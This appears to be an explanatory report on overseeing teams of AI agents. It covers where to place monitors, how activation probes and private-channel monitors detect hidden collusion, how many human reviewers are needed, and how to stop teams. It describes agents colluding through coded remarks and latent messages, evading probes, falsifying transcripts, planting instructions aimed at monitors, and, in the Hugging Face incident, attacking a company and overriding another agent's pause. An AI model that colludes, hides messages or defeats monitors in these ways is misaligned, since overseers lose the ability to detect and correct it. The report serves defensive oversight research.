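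*Near-Optimal Sensor Placement for Linear Inverse Problems* (2013) uses a theorem by Nemhauser and colleagues that turns this property into a guarantee. It also requires that having no monitors scores zero and that adding one never lowers the score. Crowley and Esnaola (2024), in *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise*, give the guarantee for k sensors as

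greedy score ≥ (1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ) × best possible score with k sensors.

This is 75% for two monitors and 70% for three. As k grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The six-agent team shows why the guarantee holds. The best pair of monitors is on the coding and summarising agents, which together see 16 handoffs. One of that pair must see at least half of the 16, so the greedy method's first choice must see at least eight. It chooses the orchestrator and sees nine, seven fewer than the best pair. Because returns diminish, adding one of the pair must close at least half of that gap, so the second choice must add at least 3.5. It adds four, which brings the greedy total to 13, or 81% of the best possible.

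The 63% is a share of the best score the budget allows, not of the misbehaviour in the team. If the best placement of ten monitors covered half of the handoffs, the greedy method would guarantee covering only about a third of all handoffs.

AgentSoV's measure also suits greedy selection. *Sensor Placement for Optimal Kalman Filtering* (2015) proves diminishing returns for a closely related measure. But Zhang and colleagues don't say how they search for the best set, so the guarantee for greedy selection may not apply to the placements they tested.

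### When the guarantee fails

*Multi-type Sensor Placement for PDE-based Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) warns that the simple greedy method can do arbitrarily badly when monitors have different costs. Suppose the orchestrator's record is so long that monitoring it costs 2 units, while monitoring any other agent costs 1, and the company has 2 units to spend. The greedy method spends both units on the orchestrator, which covers nine handoffs, or 56% of the 16 that monitoring the best pair would cover.

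Choosing monitors by handoffs per unit of cost solves this case but can fail in others. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) describes a more reliable version that tries every starting set of up to three monitors, extends each by adding those with the best gain per unit of cost, and keeps the best result. This restores the guarantee of at least 1 − 1/e of the optimal value.

Itkin studies where to add strong models that correct a group of weaker ones, and whether to buy a few strong correctors or many medium ones. In the simplest case, where every agent is connected to every other, it is best to spread the money across correctors if extra spending brings diminishing gains in quality, and to concentrate it on one only if the gains rise sharply. In tests on Qwen3 models, the gains diminished for checking facts and mathematics but increased for tracing what code does. Itkin assumes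 that correctors pull the group towards the truth, so the results may not apply to monitors that look for misbehaviour.

The guarantee also fails when two records are informative only together, like the sorted comments and the directory in the staff survey example. The second record adds more once the monitor has the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Suppose finding the problem that the pair reveals is worth 1, and two other records each reveal a trivial problem worth 0.01. With a budget of two records, the greedy method chooses the trivial ones and scores 0.02, or 2% of the best possible score.

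The company could score pairs of records instead. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, but detecting a problem spread across four agents would require scoring about 230,000 groups of four.

A good average score can also leave a serious gap. The best pair in the six-agent team misses only one handoff, the orchestrator's instruction to release the code. The company can combine the two principles by weighting each handoff according to the harm it could do. If the release instruction counts as much as ten ordinary handoffs, the greedy method chooses the orchestrator and one of the four agents that don't handle releases. This pair is the best possible under the new weights, and the guarantee still applies.

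Weights don't solve the problem of an attacker who looks for whatever the company has left uncovered. Closing one of two gaps doesn't improve the worst case while the other stays open, so returns don't diminish here either. Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008), in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*, developed a separate method for choosing observations that must serve several objectives at once, including worst-case ones.

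### The orchestrator's record as a vantage point

The orchestrator's advantage in the six-agent team comes from its position. Its record contains every request it sends to a sub-agent, so Pramod and colleagues call that record "the natural place to watch" for a harmful goal divided among several agents. In their formal model, the orchestrator is each sub-agent's user, so each request appears in both the orchestrator's record and the sub-agent's.

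In tests on single agents, monitors caught more attacks that were split into parts when they could read the agent's whole history. The tests didn't cover teams, but reading the orchestrator's record should help in a similar way, and it takes less compute than rereading every agent's history.

An orchestrator's record is less trustworthy if the orchestrator is compromised. It could describe a harmful task misleadingly or, like some agents in the Hugging Face incident, try to falsify its transcript. Each request should also appear in a sub-agent's record, so an overseer could compare the two copies in a random sample of runs. This comparison would reveal missing or altered requests, but not a false explanation that the orchestrator gave to everyone. It also requires access to the sub-agents' records, which the company may not have if another organisation runs the sub-agents.

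Direct messages between sub-agents leave another gap, because eight of the 17 handoffs in the six-agent team bypass the orchestrator. The orchestrator's record would contain the summarising agent's digest but not the hostile customer email behind it, so the email's recommendation could look like ordinary advice from another agent. The company could send every message through the orchestrator, but that would slow the team and give a compromised orchestrator more control. A separate message log would fill the gap without giving the orchestrator that control.

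Agents that nobody assigned to the same team have no designated orchestrator to monitor. The main coordinator in the Hugging Face incident emerged only during the run, so OpenAI could not have identified it beforehand. *BRA-Audit* redraws its map of the team after every round, which would help it account for new connections, but only if the system recorded them.

For such agents, a shared service may be a better place for a monitor than any single agent. If the six agents exchanged all their work through one file store, a monitor on the store would see all 17 handoffs. The company would first have to realise that agents could use the service to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did with the package server.

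## Whether hidden coordination can be detected

A monitor that reads every handoff in the six-agent team's file store could still miss collusion, because the agents might also talk somewhere else or give their words a second meaning. If the coding agent and the testing agent have agreed that "the tests look tidy" means "there is a flaw here, let it through", the monitor would see only an ordinary remark. According to *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), agents can in theory hide messages so well that nobody could detect them from the text alone.

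Agents can also communicate without words. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pass numbers from one model's internal state directly into another model's input. The paper cites tests in which these agents used 50% to 80% less text and ran three to seven times faster, so developers have a legitimate reason to build such channels. A transcript would show what the agents did afterwards, but not what they told each other.

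The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. If agents stop doing that, an overseer will need other evidence. The most studied alternative is the models' internal activity.

### A probe on every agent

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, put an activation probe on every member of a team and combined the readings. They built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test this. In its main part, committees of four agents discuss 50 cases from 17 fields and vote between two options. In one case, a hospital committee chooses which of two patients receives a liver. For the collusion run, the researchers secretly tell two members that a major donor wants the liver to go to the patient with the weaker medical case. The two plan in a private channel, then argue publicly for that patient on medical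 grounds.

The probe learns how colluders' internal activity differs from that of honest members, and scores each agent on how closely its activity resembles a colluder's. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of turning this information into a single score for the team.

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two |
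| Asymmetry Probe | A trained combination of the split and the scores' average, range and variance |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier that reads all four agents' internal activity, in order of score |
| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between the internal activity of each pair of agents |

For example, if the four scores are 2.5, 2.1, 0.3 and 0.1, Peak Suspicion is 2.5 and Deception Split is 2.3 − 0.2 = 2.1.

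The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining them, on two new sets of scenarios. The first covers six kinds of office work, in which agents might, for example, slip a security flaw through code review or push investors towards a particular stock. The second is a series of blackjack games in which one player counts cards and passes the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code that the agents invent for each game.

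The table gives AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen collusion run above a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Each figure is for whichever of the five methods did best.

| Model | Committees | Office work | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
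| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The blackjack result stands out because language models detected collusion poorly from the transcripts. Even when given examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games.

The table overstates how well the probes would work in practice, though, because an overseer has to choose a method before seeing the results. On Qwen3-32B, Activation Alignment had a perfect score on blackjack but scored 0.48 on office work, no better than guessing. When Rose and colleagues doubled the team to eight agents and kept two colluders, the best score on office work fell from 0.88 to about 0.64, although blackjack stayed close to perfect.

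A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. With false positives held to 1%, the best method caught only 38% of collusion in office work on the Llama model. Mohsin and Rahman point out that these tests had at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms. A monitor that raised none in 36 runs could still have an underlying false positive rate of about 8%.

### Why no single statistic is best

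Rose and colleagues didn't expect one method to perform best in every case. If an overseer knows exactly how scores behave with and without collusion, a classical theorem identifies the best test, which compares how likely the observed scores are in each case. But an overseer who suspects collusion doesn't know how many agents are colluding, which ones they are, or how strongly the collusion affects their scores. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and 100 agents can form about 10³⁰. Each possibility may have a different best test, and no known test is best for all of them.

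Suppose a monitor scores 100 agents, and when the agents behave harmlessly, their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares two simple statistics, each with a false positive rate of 1%.

| Effect of collusion on the scores | Recall using the highest score | Recall using the average |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's score rises by 5 | 90% | 3% |
| Ten agents' scores rise by 1.5 each | 13% | 20% |
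| All 100 agents' scores rise by 0.4 each | 4% | 95% |

The highest score suits detecting a single conspicuous agent, and the average suits detecting a faint effect across the whole team. An overseer can run both tests and allow each a false positive rate of 0.5%. Together they would catch about 87% of cases of the first pattern and 92% of the second. Running both therefore loses little detection of either pattern, but would still usually miss a group of ten agents.

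Timing raises a similar problem. The monitor should use each agent's highest score over time if agents collude rarely but leave a strong signal, and add the scores up if they collude constantly but leave a faint one.

### Watching the private channel

Kaur and colleagues monitor the hidden messages themselves. Their monitor learns what harmless messages look like, so it doesn't need examples of attacks. It has three layers:

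1. The first measures how unusual a message's numbers are compared with harmless messages in the same context.
2. The second compares what the receiver is likely to do with the message and without it.
3. The third uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the message into a few features, to look for features that are rare or absent in harmless messages. Its main purpose is to help explain an alert.

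The monitor uses the second layer's evidence only if a message passes the first layer's threshold, and the third layer's evidence only if the message passes both earlier thresholds. This stops the monitor from treating every unusual message as harmful.

The researchers tested the monitor in a simulated auction, where the harm they were looking for was a cartel that kept bids low. The second layer's score was

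fall in the expected bid + 5 × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Suppose a bidder would choose between 100 and 120 with equal probability, but after a hidden message it chooses 100 nine times out of ten. Its expected bid falls from 110 to 102, D is about 0.37, and the score is 8 + 1.84 = 9.84. The second term means that a message can raise the score even if it changes the bidder's choices without lowering the average bid.

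Kaur and colleagues told the cartel's members to suppress bids. They replaced the sender's message with a fixed code optimised to make low bids likely, and told the receiver to work out the sender's intent from it. In three of the four model families, this raised the share of low bids by about 60 percentage points.

The monitor's AUROC averaged 0.993 when both agents used the same kind of model and 0.854 when they used different kinds. Different models represent information with different numbers, so mixed pairs need an adapter to translate between them. Both averages count agents that colluded in plain text as correct detections, so they don't show how well the monitor detects hidden messages alone.

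Another test used 25 to 100 bidders, all running on the same small model, and counted only hidden collusion as positive. AUROC was at least 0.917 in every setting and reached 1.000 with 75 and 100 bidders. Each figure comes from at most 12 groups of test cases, which is too few to conclude that detection became easier as the auction grew.

By itself, the second layer scored 1.000 in all of these settings, while the other two scored between 0.5 and 0.667. Detection therefore depended on comparing the bidder's choices with and without the message, and the researchers had already run the matching cases. A platform that hosts the receiving agent could make this comparison by rerunning the agent's decision without the message, but it would have to pay for the second run.

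The monitor also examined only the cartel pairs that the researchers had scheduled to communicate, whereas a real overseer wouldn't have a list of the cartel's members. With 100 bidders, the monitor checked at most 20 messages, compared with 9,900 possible sender-receiver pairs.

### What the probes were reading

Mohsin and Rahman suspected that earlier probes had detected something easier to find than collusion. In NARCBench's committees, every colluder, but no honest agent, has received a secret instruction to collude. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, even if it couldn't detect whether the agent had decided to follow it.

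A larger test uses committees of three to eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B. The members discuss a case in public for four rounds, then vote between the option that the evidence supports and a target option. In 1,000 runs, anywhere from one member to all but one are told to steer the committee towards the target without being noticed. If there are several colluders, they share a private channel. The monitor reads the public messages and every agent's internal activity, but not the private channel or the instructions.

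Another 1,900 runs contain no collusion, and many of them are look-alikes designed to expose a monitor that relies on a shortcut.

| Look-alike | What happens |
|---|---|
| Honest private coordination | Some members receive a private briefing and share a channel, but their purpose is to make sure the committee examines the evidence |
| Refused collusion | Members receive the colluders' instruction and a note that they have decided not to go along with it, and they refuse in the private channel |
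| Open preference | Members may argue for the target, but must disclose their interest in it |
| Cost pressure | The chair openly tells everyone that cost favours the target |

Earlier tests could overstate detection because they scored runs after the vote. At that point, a rule that flags any run with a vote for the target has an AUROC of 0.990, but before the vote it detects nothing. When Mohsin and Rahman had language models judge the discussion before the vote, the models' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67. NARCBench's committee test also scores runs after the vote.

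A more serious pitfall was leaving out agents that receive an instruction to collude and refuse it. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that looks for agents whose internal state differs from normal. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators.

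Rose and colleagues took precautions against this problem by varying the wording of the instructions and checking that a probe couldn't separate two random halves of the honest agents. But neither half had received a secret instruction, so the check couldn't show whether the probe was detecting one. The blackjack scores may have the same weakness, because those games included no players who received the signalling instructions and refused to follow them.

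The auction study is less exposed to this problem. In the tests with 25 to 100 bidders, Kaur and colleagues counted agents as harmless if they had the cartel's objective but their channel was blocked, so the monitor couldn't succeed by recognising the objective.

The last pitfall is misreading a probe's lead over a monitor that reads text, which can reflect what each one receives more than how well it judges. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, so the text held almost no evidence. To estimate how much could be detected from the text, Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on the position every member took in every round. It caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate. Most attempts that left no public trace also failed, and such attempts made up only 19% of the successful ones.

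### What remains of the high scores

Mohsin and Rahman then trained better probes and compared them before the vote, on all attempts, with false positives held to 1%.

| Monitor | Attempts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained by the NARCBench method | 6% | 0.78 |
| Best language-model judge of the public discussion | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe also trained on the look-alikes | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% | 0.91 |

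Most of the 86% still comes from detecting what is in the prompt. A refuser's prompt also contains a note about its decision, so a probe can learn to identify colluders by the presence of the instruction and the absence of the note. When the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, the AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. On a second task, code review, and on two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. The probe also flagged 59% of runs in which the colluders had the instruction but never acted on it.

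Removing the instruction gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the fall. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the probe trained on agents' choices fell less under the same treatment, from 0.93 to 0.73.

For that probe, the researchers gave agents the colluders' instruction and told them that joining was their own decision. Of these, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. They all had the same prompt, so the instruction couldn't help the probe tell joiners from refusers. The probe caught 45% of the collusion, which is the fairest estimate of how much a probe can catch by reading the agents' decisions. Its worst false alarms were on honest coordinators, and training on more joiners didn't improve it.

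A probe that recognises instructions is still useful because a company can read its own prompts but may not know that a hostile email has reached the summarising agent or that somebody has tampered with a model's training. Mohsin and Rahman tested such tampering by training a collusive goal into some agents' models, without mentioning collusion in any prompt. The 86% probe almost always scored these agents higher than the same agents without the goal (AUROC 0.99).

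Its alarm threshold was much less reliable. At a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it flagged every run with the implanted goal, but also 21% to 28% of the comparison runs. The choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the runs with the implanted goal. The probes may also have detected some other trace of the training, since the researchers trained the models on colluders' replies.

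Detection also became harder when the researchers told agents that a monitor was reading their internal state. A version of the 86% probe then caught 71% of attempts, down from 87%. It caught 55% when the researchers also told colluders to avoid detection. Most of this loss came from a general fall in the probe's scores, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. None of these tests used agents trained to defeat the probe, which would be a harder challenge.

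### Collusion without an instruction

Real agents might start colluding without a prompt that suggests it. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on a set-up devised by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents check each other's work. A limit on message length prevents them from sending enough information for a proper check, but they sometimes approve the work anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. A language-model judge found that the agents had put the collusion into words in only two of these rounds.

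Three of the five methods did no better than chance. Sorted Concatenation did best, with an AUROC of 0.73. These results are hard to interpret because, as Rose and colleagues acknowledge, some of the approvals labelled as collusion may have been poor judgement instead. If half of them were careless mistakes, even a perfect collusion detector would get a low score.

Mohsin and Rahman tried their own probe on runs that Shi and colleagues had released. It scored 0.50, while a simple classifier that counts words scored 0.89, because the agents in those runs discussed the collusion openly. Similar set-ups can therefore produce both open and unspoken collusion. Using a probe alongside a text monitor is safer than replacing the monitor, since a probe alone could miss the easier cases, where agents collude openly.

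### Access to the models and the number of pairs

A company can usually probe only the models it runs itself, which is a particular problem for a team that mixes vendors' models. Suppose the six-agent team uses three models the company runs and three it rents from other vendors. The company can probe half of the agents but has internal data from both agents in only 3 of the 15 pairs.

Vendors could run the probes themselves and share the scores, but the scores would need a common scale. Neither NARCBench nor Mohsin and Rahman's test shows how to create one, because each probe was trained and tested on a single model. The auction's mixed pairs are closer to a real multi-vendor team, but Kaur and colleagues had full access to both models in each pair.

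Partial access also limits what an overseer can do about collusion. Kaur and colleagues tried to undo the cartel's influence by rerunning some agents' decisions under neutral instructions or replacing their hidden messages with neutral ones, which requires access to the model. They gave the other cartel members a written instruction to behave independently. Bids moved 35% of the way back to normal when they could intervene directly in a quarter of the cartel's agents, and 93% when they could intervene in three-quarters. Written instructions alone moved bids 12% of the way.

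The cost of looking for relationships between agents grows much faster than the team. A team of n agents contains

n(n − 1)/2 pairs,

which is 15 for six agents, 4,950 for 100, and 719,400 for 1,200, roughly the number of agents on the message board in July 2026. If a monitor needed one second of computing to compare each pair, a single pass through 1,200 agents would take more than eight days on one machine. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pairs, it would raise about 7,200 false alarms. The number of pairs also doubles if the monitor has to treat a message from one agent to another separately from a message in the other direction, as in the auction.

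Methods that start from one score per agent avoid most of this computation. Mohsin and Rahman's monitor covers every possible group of colluders without testing each one, because the most suspicious group of any given size consists of the agents with the highest scores. Once the monitor has ranked the agents, a team of 1,200 requires only 1,199 comparisons. With the 86% probe, this method identified exactly the right agents without being given their number, although on this test that mostly means it identified the agents that had received the instruction.

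The shortcut fails if each agent looks normal alone and only the relationship between two of them is unusual. The monitor then has to examine pairs of agents, but it can skip any that haven't exchanged messages or used the same service. That would exclude most pairs in an ordinary company, but it would have excluded very few on the July message board, where any agent could read the others' posts.

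### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would give agents a task in which they could benefit from colluding, without asking them to collude, and see which teams do. The researchers would also need to tell collusion from carelessness. They could repeat each suspicious run with communication between the agents blocked, as Kaur and colleagues did in the auction. If the agents still approve each other's bad work, their messages probably weren't the cause.

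The harmless runs should include agents that coordinate honestly in private and agents that consider colluding and refuse. They should greatly outnumber the collusive runs, as they would in a real company. Suppose 10 of 10,000 team runs involve collusion. A monitor with the choice probe's recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch four or five of them and raise about 100 false alarms, or more than 20 for each collusive run it caught. An overseer would want a false positive rate nearer 0.1%, at which the choice probe caught 24% of attempts. Showing that a monitor's false positive rate is that low takes about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

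The researchers would have to set the alarm threshold before the test and keep it when the work changes. Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for 1% false positives on committee votes, and the rate rose to 2.5% when they applied it to code review. When they applied a threshold set on code review to committee votes, the rate rose from 1% to 4%. They suggest recalibrating on honest work from the new task, which requires no examples of collusion, but somebody has to be confident that the work is honest.

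Finally, the monitor should have to decide before the vote, the release or the payment. Checking after every step gives it more chances to raise a false alarm, so Rose and colleagues describe a running total that allows for this. The total starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a measure of how strongly the new evidence points to collusion. If that measure averages no more than 1 for honest teams, an honest team's total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often the monitor checks. When each step is three times as likely under collusion as under honest work, the total passes 100 at the fifth step, which would be too late if the orchestrator released the code at the third. Rose and colleagues haven't yet tested the method at scale, so how often it would warn in time is unknown.

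## How much human attention the hierarchy needs

Even when a warning comes in time, someone must be free to deal with it. A company can buy more computing power for its monitors fairly quickly, but hiring and training reviewers takes longer, and each reviewer can judge only a few dozen cases a day. The number of reviewers therefore limits how many false alarms the system can handle.

### From 30,000 false alerts to 480

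Take a company that runs 30,000 agents, each taking 1,000 actions a day. The size is realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1%, a quarter of the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, would raise about

30,000 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 false alerts a day.

At ten minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours to review, which is a day's work for 625 people on eight-hour shifts.

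Ten reviewers working a combined 80 hours a day can check 480 alerts. To reduce the alerts to that number, a second automated stage would have to dismiss 98.4% of the false ones without dismissing many real ones. The table compares this target with two results from earlier tests.

| Second stage | False alerts left | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 625 |
| Dismisses 60%, like the model that checks LumiMAS's alarms | 12,000 | 250 |
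| Dismisses 94.4%, like the judge in *StepShield* | 1,680 | 35 |
| Dismisses 98.4% | 480 | 10 |

The *StepShield* figure is probably too optimistic for a second stage. Its judge was tested on ordinary harmless runs, whereas the harmless actions that reach a second stage already look suspicious.

If 30 of the day's 30 million actions are harmful and the two stages together catch 80% of them, reviewers also get 24 real alerts, which brings the total to 504. About one alert in 21 is then real.

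Grouping related alerts may save more time than improving the second stage. Agents that share a task tend to set off the same false alarm, so one explanation can account for many alerts. If each cause produced 20 alerts on average, the original 30,000 alerts would shrink to 1,500 cases, which 31 reviewers could handle without a second stage. However, a reviewer could dismiss a real alert along with the 19 harmless ones grouped with it.

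### What overload does to reviewers

A company with too few reviewers won't necessarily see a backlog, because people can clear a queue by paying less attention. Reid and colleagues call this problem oversight saturation, where agents produce more activity than reviewers can attend to. One result is automation bias, or excessive trust in an automated system. Reviewers stop forming their own understanding of the task, so they don't notice when the system is wrong. Another result is consent fatigue, where people who repeatedly get the same kind of request approve it by reflex. Eventually reviewers may lose the skills they need to judge the work.

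Reid and colleagues rely on older research into how people work with automation, including a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They report no measurements of people supervising teams of agents. The mechanisms are well studied, but this evidence doesn't show whether attention fails at 20 alerts a day or at 200.

Anthropic built auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, partly because users who kept clicking "approve" stopped paying close attention. *Claude Code auto mode*, a second-hand account, cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of requests. That doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful user would also approve most requests from a well-behaved agent. Data on how many harmful requests users approve would be better evidence.

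According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier replaces these prompts by default on several plans. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue but also give people less practice at making these decisions. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions to people, partly to keep them engaged and maintain their skills.

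They also recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. The company would watch for strain using measures such as how long alerts wait, how much time reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agents. If the load exceeded the maximum, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. In the example, a company already at its limit that wanted 3,000 more agents would first have to add an eleventh reviewer or improve its second stage.

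Such a limit would already slow some companies down. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position will be tempted to loosen the review, because every hour saved there speeds up all the work that follows.

### Deciding which alerts to read

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that people can't supervise continuously running agents by giving commands. Instead, they have to allocate their attention by deciding which agents deserve scrutiny and which behaviour justifies stepping in. An escalation rule then has to balance the burden of interrupting someone against the risk of letting the agent continue.

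Foster sets out a research agenda and tests nothing, but a simple formula captures much of the idea:

value of a review per minute = chance the alert is real × harm the review would prevent ÷ minutes it takes.

By this measure, reviewers should sometimes read a less suspicious alert first. An alert about a release to customers might have a 2% chance of being real, with 100 units of harm if it is, and take ten minutes to review. Reviewing it is worth 0.2 units a minute. Reviewing an alert about a test file, with a 50% chance of one unit of harm, takes five minutes and is worth 0.1 units a minute.

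Ranking alerts for human review also allocates attention by criticality. This is easier to justify than assigning monitors by criticality, because an alert provides evidence about what the agent has just done. Both methods can miss misbehaviour that is ranked low, so reviewers should still read a few low-ranked alerts at random.

Shorter reviews also let the same number of people handle more alerts. Reid and colleagues suggest tools that search, group and summarise agents' records, and a standard form for each handoff that states the objective, sender, receiver and delegated task. If these halved the average review time, ten people could handle 960 alerts a day. But summaries can mislead, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident found when they delegated their reading to agents. Reviewers therefore need easy access to the original records for serious alerts.

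Some decisions need no reviewer. Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits through a small trusted mechanism outside the agent. For example, if the server rejects any release without a valid test certificate, nobody has to judge whether the orchestrator's attempt to skip the tests was suspicious. This works only for limits someone can write down in advance.

### Thirty minutes to decide

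OpenAI's August 2026 rule covers its highest-priority alerts, which concern likely violations of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and staff must pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The rule takes effect only after the system pages someone, so it wouldn't have helped with the late-May warning, which never reached the leaders responsible for incident response.

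On top of that half-hour, OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes between its monitors detecting a concern and the alert, so agents could keep working for an hour. The example team of 100 agents would take about 4,200 actions in that time. An hour's delay would still be a large improvement on 19 July, when more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs.

Responders in a hurry are likely to turn to the agent's written reasoning for a quick explanation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including Anthropic's, has found that such reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in it. Even so, responders shouldn't declare an alert false on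 the strength of an innocent explanation from the agent without also seeing what it did.

A deadline also limits how long alerts can wait in a queue. Agents run day and night, so if ten reviewers work eight-hour shifts, about three are on duty at any moment. The table shows what would happen if the company applied the 30-minute rule to every alert. Its figures are based on alerts arriving at random and review times that average ten minutes but vary widely (an exponential distribution).

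| Alerts a day | Share of reviewers' time in use | Alerts unresolved after 30 minutes | Resulting pauses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 50% | 7% | 15 |
| 336 | 78% | 21% | 69 |
| 410 | 95% | 68% | 278 |

Three people can handle at most 432 alerts a day, so with 480 the queue would grow without limit. To stay in the first row, the second stage has to dismiss 99.3% of false alerts instead of 98.4%, and reviewers have to spend half their time waiting. That idle time makes a fast response possible, though a manager looking for savings might see it as waste.

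OpenAI applies the rule only to its most serious alerts, which should keep the number of alerts manageable. If there were too many, the rule could add to consent fatigue. A reviewer can avoid a pause only by declaring the alert false, and a tired reviewer with colleagues waiting has a strong incentive to do so.

### The cost of stopping a team

OpenAI wants to go further. It is building towards graded responses to misaligned behaviour, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as the end goal. That would remove the delay, along with the person who might have recognised a false alarm. Stopping without waiting for a person is worthwhile if

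p × harm done during the wait > (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful stop,

where p is the chance that the alert is real. For the 504 alerts that reach reviewers in the example, p is about 5%. If a real attack does 50 units of harm during an hour's wait, an immediate stop saves 2.4 units on average. Pausing a single agent for that hour might cost 1 unit if the alert is false, or 0.95 on average, so an automatic pause makes sense. Pausing the agent's whole team might cost 30, or 28.6 on average, and then it makes sense only with much stronger evidence.

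If any alert stopped the whole team, large teams would also stop far more often than small ones. In the example, the second stage leaves 480 false alerts a day among 30,000 agents, so an agent sets one off about once every two months on average. If the alerts are independent, a team of 100 sets off at least one on 80% of days, and stopping it each time would make it almost useless.

Stopping agents halfway through a job can itself cause damage. Suppose the login team's orchestrator has converted the customer database to a new format but hasn't yet released the code that reads it. If the system freezes every agent then, no customer can log in. Agents on other teams may already have started using the new format, so their work stalls too.

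Foster notes that ending an agent can also destroy what it has learned and its current plans, and suggests saving its state so that it can resume. Reid and colleagues recommend checkpoints so the company can return the agents to their last good state. But going back to a checkpoint discards the honest work done since, and it can't recall an email that an agent has already sent. Letting the team finish its current step would avoid some of this damage, but it would give a misbehaving agent more time. It is safer for engineers to define in advance how to complete or reverse each risky step, and for ordinary software to do this after the agents have stopped.

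A stop must also stay in force. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused because it recognised that its instructions didn't cover attacking a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Software outside the agent team should therefore enforce a pause, and only named people should be able to lift it. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

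Stopping the orchestrator may not stop the agents it created. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal down to every sub-agent and giving each agent a time limit in case the signal doesn't reach it.

Restarting can take much longer than stopping. After the July incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models' research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then examined each workload separately. On 18 August, a significant number were still paused because they had not yet met the new security requirements. OpenAI had found real weaknesses to fix, so a false alarm should cause a shorter delay, but somebody would still have to confirm that it was false before letting the agents continue.

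Smaller interventions avoid much of this problem. A graded system could block single actions on weak evidence, pause an agent on stronger evidence, and stop a team only when its members show signs of coordinating. The July incident shows the risk of responding too gradually, since stopping one of the 700 attackers would have left the rest free to continue using what it had discovered.

### Who checks the monitors

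This arithmetic depends on how much misbehaviour the monitors catch, which the company can't observe directly, because a missed action produces no alert. One way to find misses is to have a second model check the first, but both may miss the same action. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), cited by Reid and colleagues, covered more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

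That figure is a reason for caution more than a measurement of monitors. It covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often one model catches the other's mistake. A company can measure that by running both monitors on the same known cases. If they miss mostly the same ones, the second monitor adds little but may double the computing bill.

Using models from different suppliers should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The AI Village agents that spent four days looking for a non-existent contact list came from several companies. In the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, one participant also warned that an agent might plant instructions aimed at the monitor. Such instructions could mislead two monitors that read the same text.

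Seeded tests check the people as well as the models. The company inserts invented failures, or replays of real near misses, into the stream of work and counts how many the system catches. It can insert them before the first monitor to test the whole chain, or into the review queue to test only the reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest also giving reviewers plenty of time to judge some past cases, then comparing those judgements with what they catch under a normal load. The difference estimates how many cases reviewers miss because of their workload.

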